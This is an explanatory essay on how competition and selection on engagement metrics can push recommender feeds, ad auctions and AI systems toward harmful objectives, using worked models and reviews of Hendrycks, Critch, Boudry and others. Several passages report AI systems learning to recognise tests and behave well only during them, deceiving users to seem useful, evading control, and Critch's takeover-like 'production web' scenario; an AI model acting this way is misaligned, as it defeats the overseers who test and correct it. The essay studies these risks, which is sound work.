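# How competition can push deployed AI and recommender systems toward harmful objectives

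## What the argument says and what would count as evidence

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as posts in a social media feed or videos on a home page. Companies keep changing these systems after launch, and the advertisers and publishers who depend on them keep changing what they supply. Some writers argue that these changes can make a harmless system harmful even though nobody wants that result, and that competition speeds this up. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) and *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) present general versions of this argument that cover all kinds of AI, including chatbots.

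Suppose a company launches a feed meant to show people what they like. Its engineers cannot measure liking directly, so they measure engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Publishers notice which headlines get clicks and write more of them. Advertisers try several versions of each ad and spend their money on the one that sells. The company's product team tests changes to the feed and keeps whatever increases use. A rival app does the same, and when it begins to take users away, the team runs more tests. Some years later, the headlines are angrier and people spend more time on the feed than they say they want to, although no one involved aimed for either result.

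The feed's effective objective has changed. A system's effective objective is what its behaviour promotes, whatever its designers say it is for. Such a change is drift if it builds up after launch and no single actor chose it as a goal. The supposed cause is selection pressure, which is any process that keeps or copies some versions of a system more often than others because they score better on some measure. The argument has five premises.

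1. Versions vary. Headlines, ads, ranking rules and whole products come in many forms.
2. A metric decides which versions survive. The metric is the number by which people compare versions, such as clicks, watch time, sales or user ratings.
3. People copy the survivors. The winner becomes the base for the next round, and rivals imitate it.
4. The metric parts from people's welfare. Some changes raise the number and leave users or bystanders worse off.
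5. Nothing corrects the gap fast enough. Departing users, bad publicity, law and the company's own restraint act too late or too weakly.

If all five premises hold, the effective objective drifts toward the metric, and harm grows as it does. Premises 1 to 3 restate the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies them to feeds: companies keep and tune the formats that hook users, drop those that don't, and fall behind competitors if they refuse to take part. These three premises are easy to accept because companies do much of this openly, but they imply only that the metric will rise. For example, a baker who keeps making the loaves that sell satisfies all three without harming anyone.

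The case for harm therefore rests on premises 4 and 5. In an essay on aligning recommender systems with users' values, Vendrov and Nixon argue that the easy metrics correlate only weakly with what users care about. In a note added in 2021, they conceded that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative".

Selecting versions of a product by a metric that is only weakly correlated with welfare can help users in the product's early years and hurt them later, even if the metric never changes. Let a version's score be M = U + X, where U comes from being useful and X from anything else that holds attention, such as a misleading headline. Let welfare be W = U − cX, where c is the harm per unit of X. If U and X are independent and normally distributed across versions, keeping the high scorers raises the average of each in proportion to its variance, so average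 welfare changes in proportion to Var(U) − c·Var(X). Selection therefore helps users while versions differ mainly in usefulness, but hurts them once the useful improvements have run out and the remaining differences lie mostly in X.

### How a feed ranks posts

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and models predict how the user will engage with each one. Filters remove posts that are old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last stage mixes in advertisements. In its description of the May 2026 version, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that a model predicts, from liking and replying to blocking and reporting, and gives the rule that combines them:

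score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. In an example with three posts and three actions, a like counts 1, a reply 27 and a block −100. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the 27-to-1 ratio of replies to likes comes from documentation the company released in 2023. The other numbers are invented for this example.

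| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(block) | Score if a reply counts 27 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.225 | 0.095 |
| A guide to mending a bicycle | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.158 | 0.054 |
| An insult to a rival team's fans | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.0020 | 0.640 | −0.140 |

When the reply weight is 27, the insult ranks first, even though it has the fewest expected likes and is twenty times as likely as the photo to provoke a block. The insult drops to last when the reply weight is 1, although the readers and predictions are the same in both columns. An engineer who kept the reply weight at 27 would have to set the block weight to about −320 for the photo to outrank the insult.

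Some changes to a post also raise its score under the formula. Raising the photo's chance of a reply from 0.5% to 1% adds as much to its score as raising its chance of a like from 10% to 23.5%. A friendly question or a provocation in the caption might increase the chance of a reply by that much.

### How an ad auction ranks advertisements

An ad auction automatically decides which advertisement appears in a free slot. *An Adaptive Online Ad Auction Scoring Algorithm for Revenue Maximization* (2012) describes the older rule for search engines, which ranks advertisers by bid times predicted clickthrough rate and has each pay the least that would keep its place. Platforms have since added a term for quality. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists the quality of the ad and its landing page, minimum thresholds, and the context of the search. On Facebook, the ad with the highest "total value" wins, a combination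 of bid, estimated action rates, and quality and relevance, according to the company's explanation in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). The advertiser chooses which action counts. If it chooses app installations, the system delivers the ad to people who are likelier to install the app, according to Meta's *Bidding overview*.

A simplified version of the rule is:

total value = bid × predicted response + quality

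Suppose one advertiser bids $20 for a sale, with a predicted 0.5% chance that this user buys and a quality term worth 2 cents, for a total of 12 cents. A second bids $8, with a 2% chance and a quality term of minus 1 cent, for a total of 15 cents. The second wins with less than half the bid, and under the pay-the-minimum rule owes $6.50 for a sale. The loser could win next time by bidding more than $26, or by rewriting the ad until its predicted chance of a sale passes 0.65%. Rewriting is usually cheaper, and it may make the offer clearer or more misleading.

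The quality term accounts for users' dislike of an ad. *Close Enough?* (2022) describes how Facebook derives it partly from people hiding or commenting on the ad. The term cannot capture harms that the viewer doesn't notice or harms to other people. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this omission by writing the welfare from showing an ad as v + e, where v is the ad's value to the advertiser and e is its effect on everyone outside the deal. A standard auction picks the highest v. Because e has no lower limit, welfare can be arbitrarily negative even when the sale is perfectly efficient.

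### Where selection acts

Selection can also act on the material that outsiders, such as publishers and advertisers, supply to a system as they learn what its ranking code rewards. Bekavac and Mayer note that most commentary on X's 2025 release consists of informal posts whose writers try to reverse-engineer the algorithm or to gain wider reach. Some of this adaptation is automatic. *Conversion-Based Dynamic-Creative-Optimization in Native Advertising* (2022) describes a Yahoo system in which an advertiser supplies two titles, three images and three descriptions. The software treats these as 18 possible ads, and the eligible ad with the highest score wins the slot. A feed's effective objective can drift in this way without any change to its code, because the material it ranks has changed.

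Product teams select between versions of a system. Their main tool is the A/B test, in which they randomly give some users one version and other users another, then usually keep the version with the better score. Random assignment makes the test reliable for the outcomes it measures during the weeks it runs, but the test gives no information about outcomes the team didn't measure. Small gains also compound, so fifty successive changes that each add 1% to time spent increase it by 64% in total, even though each looked minor when the team approved it. Chatbot developers can select for higher user ratings in the same way, either by comparing versions or by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples or rewards).

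Markets select among whole firms and models. People move to the app that holds their attention, advertisers follow the audience, and businesses buy the model that is best at selling. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), language models tuned to win over audiences made small gains, but their deception rose sharply. Market selection need not favor harmful systems, though. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes regulators among those whose choices determine which systems people use, copy or ban, and customers may leave a product they have come to distrust.

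### Arguments that look similar

The selection argument predicts that a system that starts out acceptable will get worse, and that the same pressures will gradually undo a repair. A bad objective set at launch is a different problem. If a company launches its feed with a weight of 27 on replies and an insult ranks first that day, the designers chose a bad weight and can change it.

Deliberate misuse differs from the harms the selection argument describes in who is responsible. Critch and Russell sort large-scale harms from AI by whether a unified group made the technology and whether that group expected a major effect on society, foresaw harm or intended it. Whoever runs a disinformation campaign wants the result. The selection argument concerns harms at the other end of their scheme, where many parties contribute and nobody is mainly accountable. A case that began as drift can become what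 Critch and Russell call willful indifference once a company's own researchers have documented the harm and the company carries on for profit.

The third confusion is the most common, because a flawed metric can cause harm without any competitor. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender trained to maximise engagement. Its best policy could be to steer people into a long video series, since viewers continue partly because of the time they have already spent on it. The example requires no rival platform or advertiser. A monopolist's recommender with an engagement target could learn the same policy, so a harmful feed in a competitive market does not prove that competition made it harmful.

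### Four questions for the evidence

1. Does the metric part from welfare? An answer needs a measure of welfare separate from the metric, such as people's considered preferences, their health, or losses to third parties. It also needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change even when nobody manipulates them, and often for the better, so a comparison of users before and after proves little; the useful comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. Estimates of the total cost remain rough. Parker and colleagues simulated penalties for harmful political ads on one large platform and got a gain of $1–10 million a month, a figure they call illustrative and too inaccurate to serve as a forecast.

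2. Do actors' adjustments move the system toward the metric? A snapshot of a bad feed cannot settle this. It takes a series of versions, with some record of why people kept the ones they kept. Outsiders rarely have that. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's live code depends on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Tests from outside can show that a feed favours some kind of post, but not why.

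3. Does competition add to this, beyond what a monopolist would do? Here the right comparison is between one firm and several, all pursuing the same metric. The effect could even be negative. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, simulated a network of cooperators and cheats in which a recommender suggests new contacts. Users look for a new contact only when stuck with a cheat, so a recommender that supplies more cheats gets more use. Competition between recommenders generally left this toy society better off than engagement-maximising recommenders did. The model is far too simple to predict what real platforms do, but it does show that harm from competition needs evidence of its own.

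4. Does the harm accumulate and become severe? Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that every item a person sees can be acceptable while the sequence does damage, and that safety checks on single outputs would miss it. They also explain why such damage is hard to establish. If someone grows more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. Averages can hide a badly affected minority, and a search through many subgroups can turn up a minority that is not there. Good evidence would follow the same people over time, alongside a comparison group, with the harm specified in advance. Severity then needs its own measurement, because a slight effect on a billion users makes a large total without gravely harming any of them.

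## The argument from natural selection, and how far it reaches

The first three premises of the selection argument restate conditions that Lewontin published in 1970. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, list them: individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. The conditions do not mention genes, so they can apply to headlines, software or companies. Hendrycks adds a stricter version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which requires that the trait itself help cause the difference in copying. If the publisher with the biggest marketing budget also writes lurid headlines, such headlines will become more common, but the budget may be the only cause.

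The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, gives the change in a trait's average from one round of copying to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

- z is how much of the trait a version has, and z̄ is the average across all versions.
- w is the number of copies a version leaves in the next round, and w̄ is the average of that number.
- Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive when versions with more of the trait leave more copies.
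- Δz is the difference between a version and its own copies. E(w × Δz) / w̄ is the average of that difference across all the copies.

The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures changes made during copying, as when an editor tones down a headline before reusing it. The equation is true by definition for any population, so it cannot show that harmful traits will spread, which depends on the values of the two terms.

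### A worked example

Suppose 10% of a product's versions are manipulative, and people keep a manipulative version 5% more often per round than an honest one. Manipulative versions have z = 1 and w = 1.05, while honest ones have z = 0 and w = 1. The covariance is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0045, and w̄ is 1.005. If the copies are exact, the manipulative share rises by 0.45 percentage points, to 10.45%.

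Each round multiplies the ratio of manipulative to honest versions by 1.05. The ratio starts at 1 to 9, so manipulative versions make up half of the total once it has grown ninefold, which takes about 45 rounds. Another 45 rounds bring them to about 90%. A publisher that chooses new headlines every day would complete 45 rounds in a month and a half, and an advertiser that revises its campaign weekly would take most of a year. If a round is a year in which stronger companies take business from weaker ones, the same change takes 45 years.

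If reviewers find a share m of the manipulative versions each round and make them honest, manipulative versions multiply by 1.05 × (1 − m) per round, while honest ones only replace themselves. Manipulative versions therefore die out when m is greater than 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. A smaller m still helps, because it holds the manipulative share at 1 − 21m in the long run.

| Manipulative versions corrected per round | Long-run manipulative share |
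|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 2% | 58% |
| 3% | 37% |
| 4% | 16% |
| 5% | 0% |

A small advantage can thus transform a population that nobody reviews, but modest review can cancel that advantage. If the advantage doubles to 10%, reviewers must correct about 9.1% per round to eliminate manipulation. The outcome depends on how strong selection is relative to correction, and a system can meet Lewontin's conditions with any combination of the two.

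Reviewers may also catch blatant manipulation more easily than subtle manipulation. Suppose they correct 8% of the blatant versions each round but only 4% of the subtle ones. Blatant versions then shrink by about 3.4% a round, while subtle ones, when rare, grow by about 0.8%. In the long run, 16% of versions are subtly manipulative and almost none are blatant, so a reviewer who could recognise only the blatant kind would wrongly report that the corrections had fully worked.

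### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may build unselfish systems, but others will build selfish ones that outcompete them.

"Selfish" here means any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. Hendrycks counts an app that removes users' controls to make it harder for them to stop using it, and an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless. By this definition, a power loom that replaced a weaver would also be selfish. The claim that selfish systems will spread is therefore easier to accept, and less alarming, than it sounds. The catastrophic conclusion depends on further claims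 about what the systems can do and who can stop them.

Hendrycks argues that AI meets each of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Systems vary because companies, armies and private users want different things and adapt models accordingly. They resemble their predecessors because developers copy code, reuse training data and imitate rivals. The Price equation requires only some similarity between one generation and the next, so the copying need not be exact. People also adopt some systems more widely than others. Hendrycks adds that AI could eventually pass through many generations in minutes, so even weak selection would have time to act.

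The argument is that selfish traits would win partly because they give an AI more options. An AI that merely avoids getting caught can do things that one that never breaks the law can't, so it does better whenever an undetected violation brings an advantage. People also adopt systems that seem useful, and an AI that knows more than its users can seem useful by telling them what they expect to hear. Finally, companies are less likely to switch off a system if their daily operations depend on it.

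Many animals evolved to help one another, but Hendrycks doubts that the same reasons would lead AIs to help people. Animals return favours when they expect to need more in future, but people would have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also favour their relatives, and AIs would resemble one another much more than they resemble us.

The paper's historical evidence is mixed. Engineers could read the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The neural networks that replaced such programs perform better, but people understand them less, and Hendrycks takes this as a sign that competition erodes safety. The paper also describes the evolution of web browsers, in which competition helped users. Internet Explorer had a monopolist's backing but lost because people found it slow, insecure and unable to display many sites. Microsoft then switched to the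 technology underlying its rival Chrome. People would have more trouble noticing that a feed was making them lonelier than that a browser was slow, so selection by user choice offers less protection against harmful feeds.

Hendrycks also explains why testing might not remove selfish traits. If developers discard every model that misbehaves in a test, the models they keep may still misbehave outside tests. Volkswagen installed software that reduced an engine's emissions during tests and let them rise on the road. A sufficiently capable AI could likewise learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them, or it could develop selfish plans only after its release. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished predatory behaviour for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because predatory people restrain themselves when they expect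 punishment.

These examples show that a predictable test is weak, but correction may still be possible. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and a company or regulator could likewise sample what a deployed system does with real users. That would raise the correction rate for subtle misbehaviour, though it would not help with harm that auditors cannot recognise.

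### From Moloch to the production web

Writers described competition that hurts its participants well before Hendrycks applied evolutionary theory to AI. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named the problem after Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month. A farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses $1, so every farmer has a reason to switch it off. If they all do, each saves $300 but loses $1,000.

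Alexander claims that when a competition rewards one thing, competitors who sacrifice everything else for it displace those who don't. He also lists forces that slow this down: physical limits, spare resources, the need to please customers, and coordination. The fish farm example doesn't depend on natural selection, because every farmer can work out what pays. Incentives and selection often push in the same direction, but incentives can act immediately, before any farm fails.

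David Manheim applied similar reasoning to AI in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The paper extends Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, to cases with several optimisers. They may steer a shared environment by accident, fail to coordinate, take over one another's goals or feed one another false inputs, as when a publisher buys fake clicks to fool a recommender. These failures can begin as soon as two systems interact, without a long period of evolution.

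Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine competing AI services that learn to make phantom restaurant bookings so that their users always get a table. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems react to the apparent demand. Hundreds of people cannot get dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system has met its objective.

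*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) takes the idea to its extreme. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to stay away. Critch suspects that some races in AI are similar, so that fixing or closing one company would not stop them.

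Critch illustrates this with a story about a "production web":

1. Companies buy software that automates management. Those that automate most make faster deals, and the others fall behind.
2. Automated companies in construction, utilities, manufacturing and other industries trade increasingly with one another, until they can operate without any input from outside.
3. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. In one variant, countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind countries with lax ones.
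4. People receive plentiful cheap goods, so nobody can prove harm in court.
5. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not. Humanity dies out.

In other variants, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending is the same. Critch attributes it to competitive pressure, which keeps eliminating slow producers, whoever they are. The remedy would be to reduce that pressure and build ways for companies to cooperate, as well as to make each AI system safe.

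In the discussion below the post, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, asked why any company would have such a goal if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that competition may force companies to produce and invest efficiently, but it does not determine what the owners do with the proceeds. An aligned automated chief executive would warn the board of the coming disaster. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them for people as other systems worked to build factories. Christiano also noted that the story describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of their training, which makes it sound like a story about misaligned AI, with competition in the background.

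Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that companies would give it up little by little. At first the automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to decide without them and accepts that more decisions will go wrong. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but none will keep them if the others don't. Critch called this a failure to bargain and warned that tiny imperfections compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero.

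That arithmetic assumes that nobody corrects errors. A board that reviewed results once a year could undo many errors, even if it no longer approved each decision. Christiano and Critch disagree more deeply about how much a company loses by looking after people. Christiano thinks it loses very little. Critch agrees about the long run, but expects ruthless competitors to gain a decisive lead early. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, added that aligned systems could design the cooperative systems that Critch wants. If so, companies might need less help with bargaining than Critch supposes, although someone would still have to begin before the ruthless competitors had won.

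Christiano's objection seems to me strongest as a reply to the extinction story, and it offers little comfort to the users of a feed.

A feed that wears its users down can greatly benefit the shareholders of the company that runs it. But even those shareholders can lose more as customers or neighbours than they gain from a rising share price.

### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they regard those conditions as a bare minimum. In a typical biological case, small random changes arise, offspring inherit from a few parents, and nobody plans the result. AI developers make large deliberate changes and borrow freely from rivals. Above all, they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Boudry and Friederich compare this to the domestication of animals, where ruthless competition among breeders can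 still produce docile animals if that is what the breeders want.

Hendrycks had anticipated this objection, arguing that people under competitive pressure don't choose freely. They select whatever keeps them in business, and a developer who selects for safety may lose to one who doesn't. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already counts as natural selection.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes the paper's warning that companies may select for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement, virality or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that these platforms are breeders too. In Boudry's view, they may do social harm,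 as tobacco companies did when they designed cigarettes to be addictive, but the harm comes from people pursuing profit, not from blind evolution.

This answer leaves most of the selection argument intact for feeds and advertisements. Harm can spread whenever people select on a measure that doesn't count it, whether or not they have foresight. Dog breeders who wanted flat faces produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe, without breeding for that trait. Boudry also suggests that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one dangerous type. This is less reassuring for advertisers and platforms, because many of them select on the same few measures, such as clicks and sales.

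The distinction between blind selection and breeding matters more for the catastrophic version of the argument. Blind selection favors any trait that helps a system survive, including resistance to control, whereas a breeder selects for what they measure and can change the measure. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this division by having people decide which systems receive computing resources while the AI programs design their successors. A program could then produce dangerous descendants, but they would multiply only if people kept giving them resources.

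Boudry contrasts two existing systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite themselves, but human-chosen tests largely determine which agents reproduce. In Tierra, a simulated world, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without human supervision. Parasites and deception have evolved in Tierra. Commercial AI development looks much more like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

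Boudry quotes an objection by Müller and colleagues that animal breeders do not usually select for traits that affect control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability. Boudry replies that chess programs far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. Chess programs are weak evidence about AI agents, however, because they can only move pieces on a board. Boudry accepts the same paper's warning that imperfect attempts to eradicate self-replicating AI would favour the strains best at evading them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Partly for that reason, according to HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

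### When competition is weak

Selection among companies is often much weaker than selection among headlines. The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a company survives by making a profit, even if it isn't the largest possible profit. Suppose that refusing a manipulative practice costs a company 5% of its revenue. A company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $70 million would still earn $25 million. If its costs were $97 million, it would lose $2 million and might have to adopt the practice or close. The wealthiest platforms can therefore refuse more of these practices than a struggling publisher can.

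Later economists added reasons for doubt. Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that biological analogies are misleading because companies act on purpose. Sidney Winter argued in the 1960s that selection favours the most profitable companies only if they use their profits to grow and keep the methods that made them profitable. Selection need not favour a profitable company that pays out its profits, or one that changes its methods when its managers change.

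Managers can face pressure to raise a company's metric even when selection among companies is weak, because even a monopolist may pay them bonuses for doing so. High profits let a monopolist stop pursuing the metric, but only if its managers want to stop.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks the same question about civilisation as a whole. An "evolutionary future" is one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. But early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they displaced. If this account is right, competition lowered human welfare across most of the world for a very long time, and no one could stop it.

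According to Assadi, any one of three conditions could remove the pressure. A world government could ban a practice that gives an advantage, or many actors could agree to avoid it. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that people could ignore their competitors, as some hunter-gatherers did on islands that farmers could not reach. Assadi assumes for the sake of argument that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three are absent, and multiplies the chances that each will be absent. If each has a 50% chance of being absent, given that the earlier ones are, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%.

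The same conditions have smaller counterparts in business. A law can bind every platform in a country, and rivals can agree on a common standard if competition law lets them. A platform whose users cannot easily leave has something like a defensive advantage. This could make things better or worse, because the platform can give up some engagement or treat its users badly without losing them to a rival.

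Assadi also explains why modern experience may mislead us about the long run. People today have far more wealth than they need to survive, so they can make choices that competition would otherwise punish. Technology also changes so quickly that a practice may become obsolete before it has spread everywhere. In the worked example, if a new kind of product arrived every 20 rounds, it would interrupt the spread of manipulative versions when their share was about 23%. If growth and invention slowed down, selection would have more time to act. This reasoning applies better to companies and institutions than to headlines, which can go through dozens of rounds before anything else changes.

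### From commercial harm to catastrophe

A feed that maximises engagement needs living people who click, and an advertiser needs customers with money. Their metrics can reward making people angry, distracted or poorer, but not doing without people altogether. Commercial harm of this kind could therefore threaten humanity only if something else changed, as in Critch's story, where companies become able to prosper by trading only with one another.

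*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how this could happen without a sudden takeover. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to object. These losses could reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence governments, which could ignore voters' complaints if they no longer needed people's taxes.

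Christiano's objection also applies here. People might lose their jobs but keep their shares, their votes and AI advisers that pursue their interests. Pensioners do little paid work, and many still live comfortably because they vote and the law protects their savings. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and among police officers and judges who are also people. It is much less clear that legal rights would last if those who enforced them needed nothing from the people who held them.

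In the terms of the worked example, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a correction rate that falls as the process continues. Trivedi and colleagues describe how this could happen in medicine. Senior radiologists who rely on AI lose practice at reading scans without it, and junior ones learn from the AI's annotations. Both groups then catch fewer of the AI's errors, and the AI learns from their approval.

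A falling correction rate can create a tipping point. Suppose reviewers correct 6% of manipulative versions per round when these are rare, but the rate falls steadily as manipulation spreads and reaches zero when half the versions are manipulative. With the same 5% advantage as before, manipulative versions die out if they start below about 17% and take over completely if they start above it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a long record of successful correction might not guarantee future success.

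Boudry expects a less dramatic outcome even if some AI systems escape human control and reproduce. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Boudry acknowledges one exception, the large animals that early humans wiped out, but argues that those animals were slow-witted, while escaped AIs would face capable, well-behaved AIs. This reply depends on defenders keeping pace, which *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts. It would therefore be useful to know whether human overseers are getting better or worse at catching AI systems' mistakes, and whether they can still act on what they find.

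## Economic models of competing advertisers, content makers and platforms

Competitors can often work out what is profitable, as Alexander's fish farmers did. Economists model such competitors with game theory, writing down each participant's options and rewards and then looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can do better by changing only their own. This lets them separate the harm that competition causes from the harm that a single company would do anyway.

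### A race between two creators

Suppose two creators each have ten hours to make a video. An hour spent on quality, such as research or editing, adds 1 to the video's engagement and 1 to its value for the user. An hour spent on bait, such as a misleading opening, adds 2 to engagement and subtracts 1 from value. The platform gives every view to the more engaging video, or splits the views if they tie.

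| Hours of bait in each video | Engagement | Value to the user | Each creator's share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 50% |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | −10 | 50% |

Both creators begin by spending ten hours on quality. If one moves an hour from quality to bait, that video scores 11 to the other's 10 and gets every view. The other creator can respond with two hours of bait, and this continues until both spend all ten hours on bait. Each still gets half the views, but the user now gets a video worth −10. If either creator went back to quality alone, the other would take the whole audience.

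The race stops earlier if users can tell what a video is worth and leave when its value falls below zero. Five hours of bait bring the value to zero, and a creator who added a sixth would have no viewers. Users who can leave therefore avoid a loss, but they are no better off than if the feed didn't exist.

Rivalry causes the harm in this example because the creators earn money from views. A single owner of both channels would get every view whatever the videos contained, and so would gain nothing from bait. If the platform paid for engagement instead, the same owner would put in five hours of bait even without a rival, because each view would bring 15 rather than 10.

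### Clickbait and quality

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) analyses a more general competition, in which creators also decide how much effort to put in. Two or more creators each make one item and choose how much quality and how much "gaming", such as clickbait or outrage, to put into it. Both increase engagement, but quality makes the item better for users and gaming makes it worse. Gaming also increases engagement more than quality does for the same cost. The platform shows each user the most engaging item among those that the user values at zero or more. Creators earn 1 per view and pay the cost of production even if their item is never shown.

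A creator who always made the same item would lose to a rival who made a slightly more engaging one, so in equilibrium creators vary their effort at random. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users tolerate gaming equally and gaming takes some effort, then of any two items that can appear in equilibrium, the one with more gaming has at least as much quality. More gaming without more quality would drive users away, so in the first example, a creator with twelve hours instead of ten would spend six on bait and six on quality.

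They also looked for this pattern on Twitter, measuring gaming by the anger readers saw in a tweet and quality by its number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. Likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation is poor evidence about quality.

The paper's other main results use a linear version of the model:

- engagement = q + g
- value to the user = q − g/t + α
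- cost to the creator = q + γg

Here q is quality, g is gaming, t is the user's tolerance for gaming, and α is the value of an item that took no effort. The cost of gaming relative to quality is γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. With two creators, t = 1 and α = 1, the formulas give these averages in equilibrium:

| How the platform chooses | Quality of the item the user sees | Value to the user |
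|---|---|---|
| By engagement, when gaming is free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, when gaming costs half as much as quality (γ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tolerance for bait and α is positive, ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than choosing content at random. Random choice does better because it gives creators no reason to add bait, although it gives them no reason to add quality either. If α is zero or negative, users get no benefit under either method.

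They also prove that, with identical users and a large enough α, the quality users see falls as gaming becomes harder, because creators spend more of their effort on gaming. They conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which makes gaming easier. But this can leave users worse off. In the table, when γ falls from 0.5 to 0, quality rises from 0.14 to 0.67, but the value to users falls from 0.08 to 0 because the extra gaming cancels the benefit.

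The results are less clear when users differ. With two kinds of user, ranking by engagement can be better or worse than choosing at random. With many kinds, it can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator aims at one small group and invests little. A platform that cared only about engagement might then do better to rank by quality, if it could measure quality.

The model optimistically assumes that users judge an item correctly before they consume it, whereas clickbait usually works because they can't.

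### When the platform ranks by value

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models competition without bait. The platform shows each user the item with the highest estimated value for that user, so creators can win only by making something better or better suited to the audience. In the simplest case, all users have the same taste, a view is worth 1, and a unit of quality costs 1. A lone creator would make no effort, because users would see the item anyway. Adding a second creator raises the average quality of the winning item to 0.67. With ten creators, the average falls to 0.53, and it approaches 0.5 as more join, because each creator is less likely to win and so invests less.

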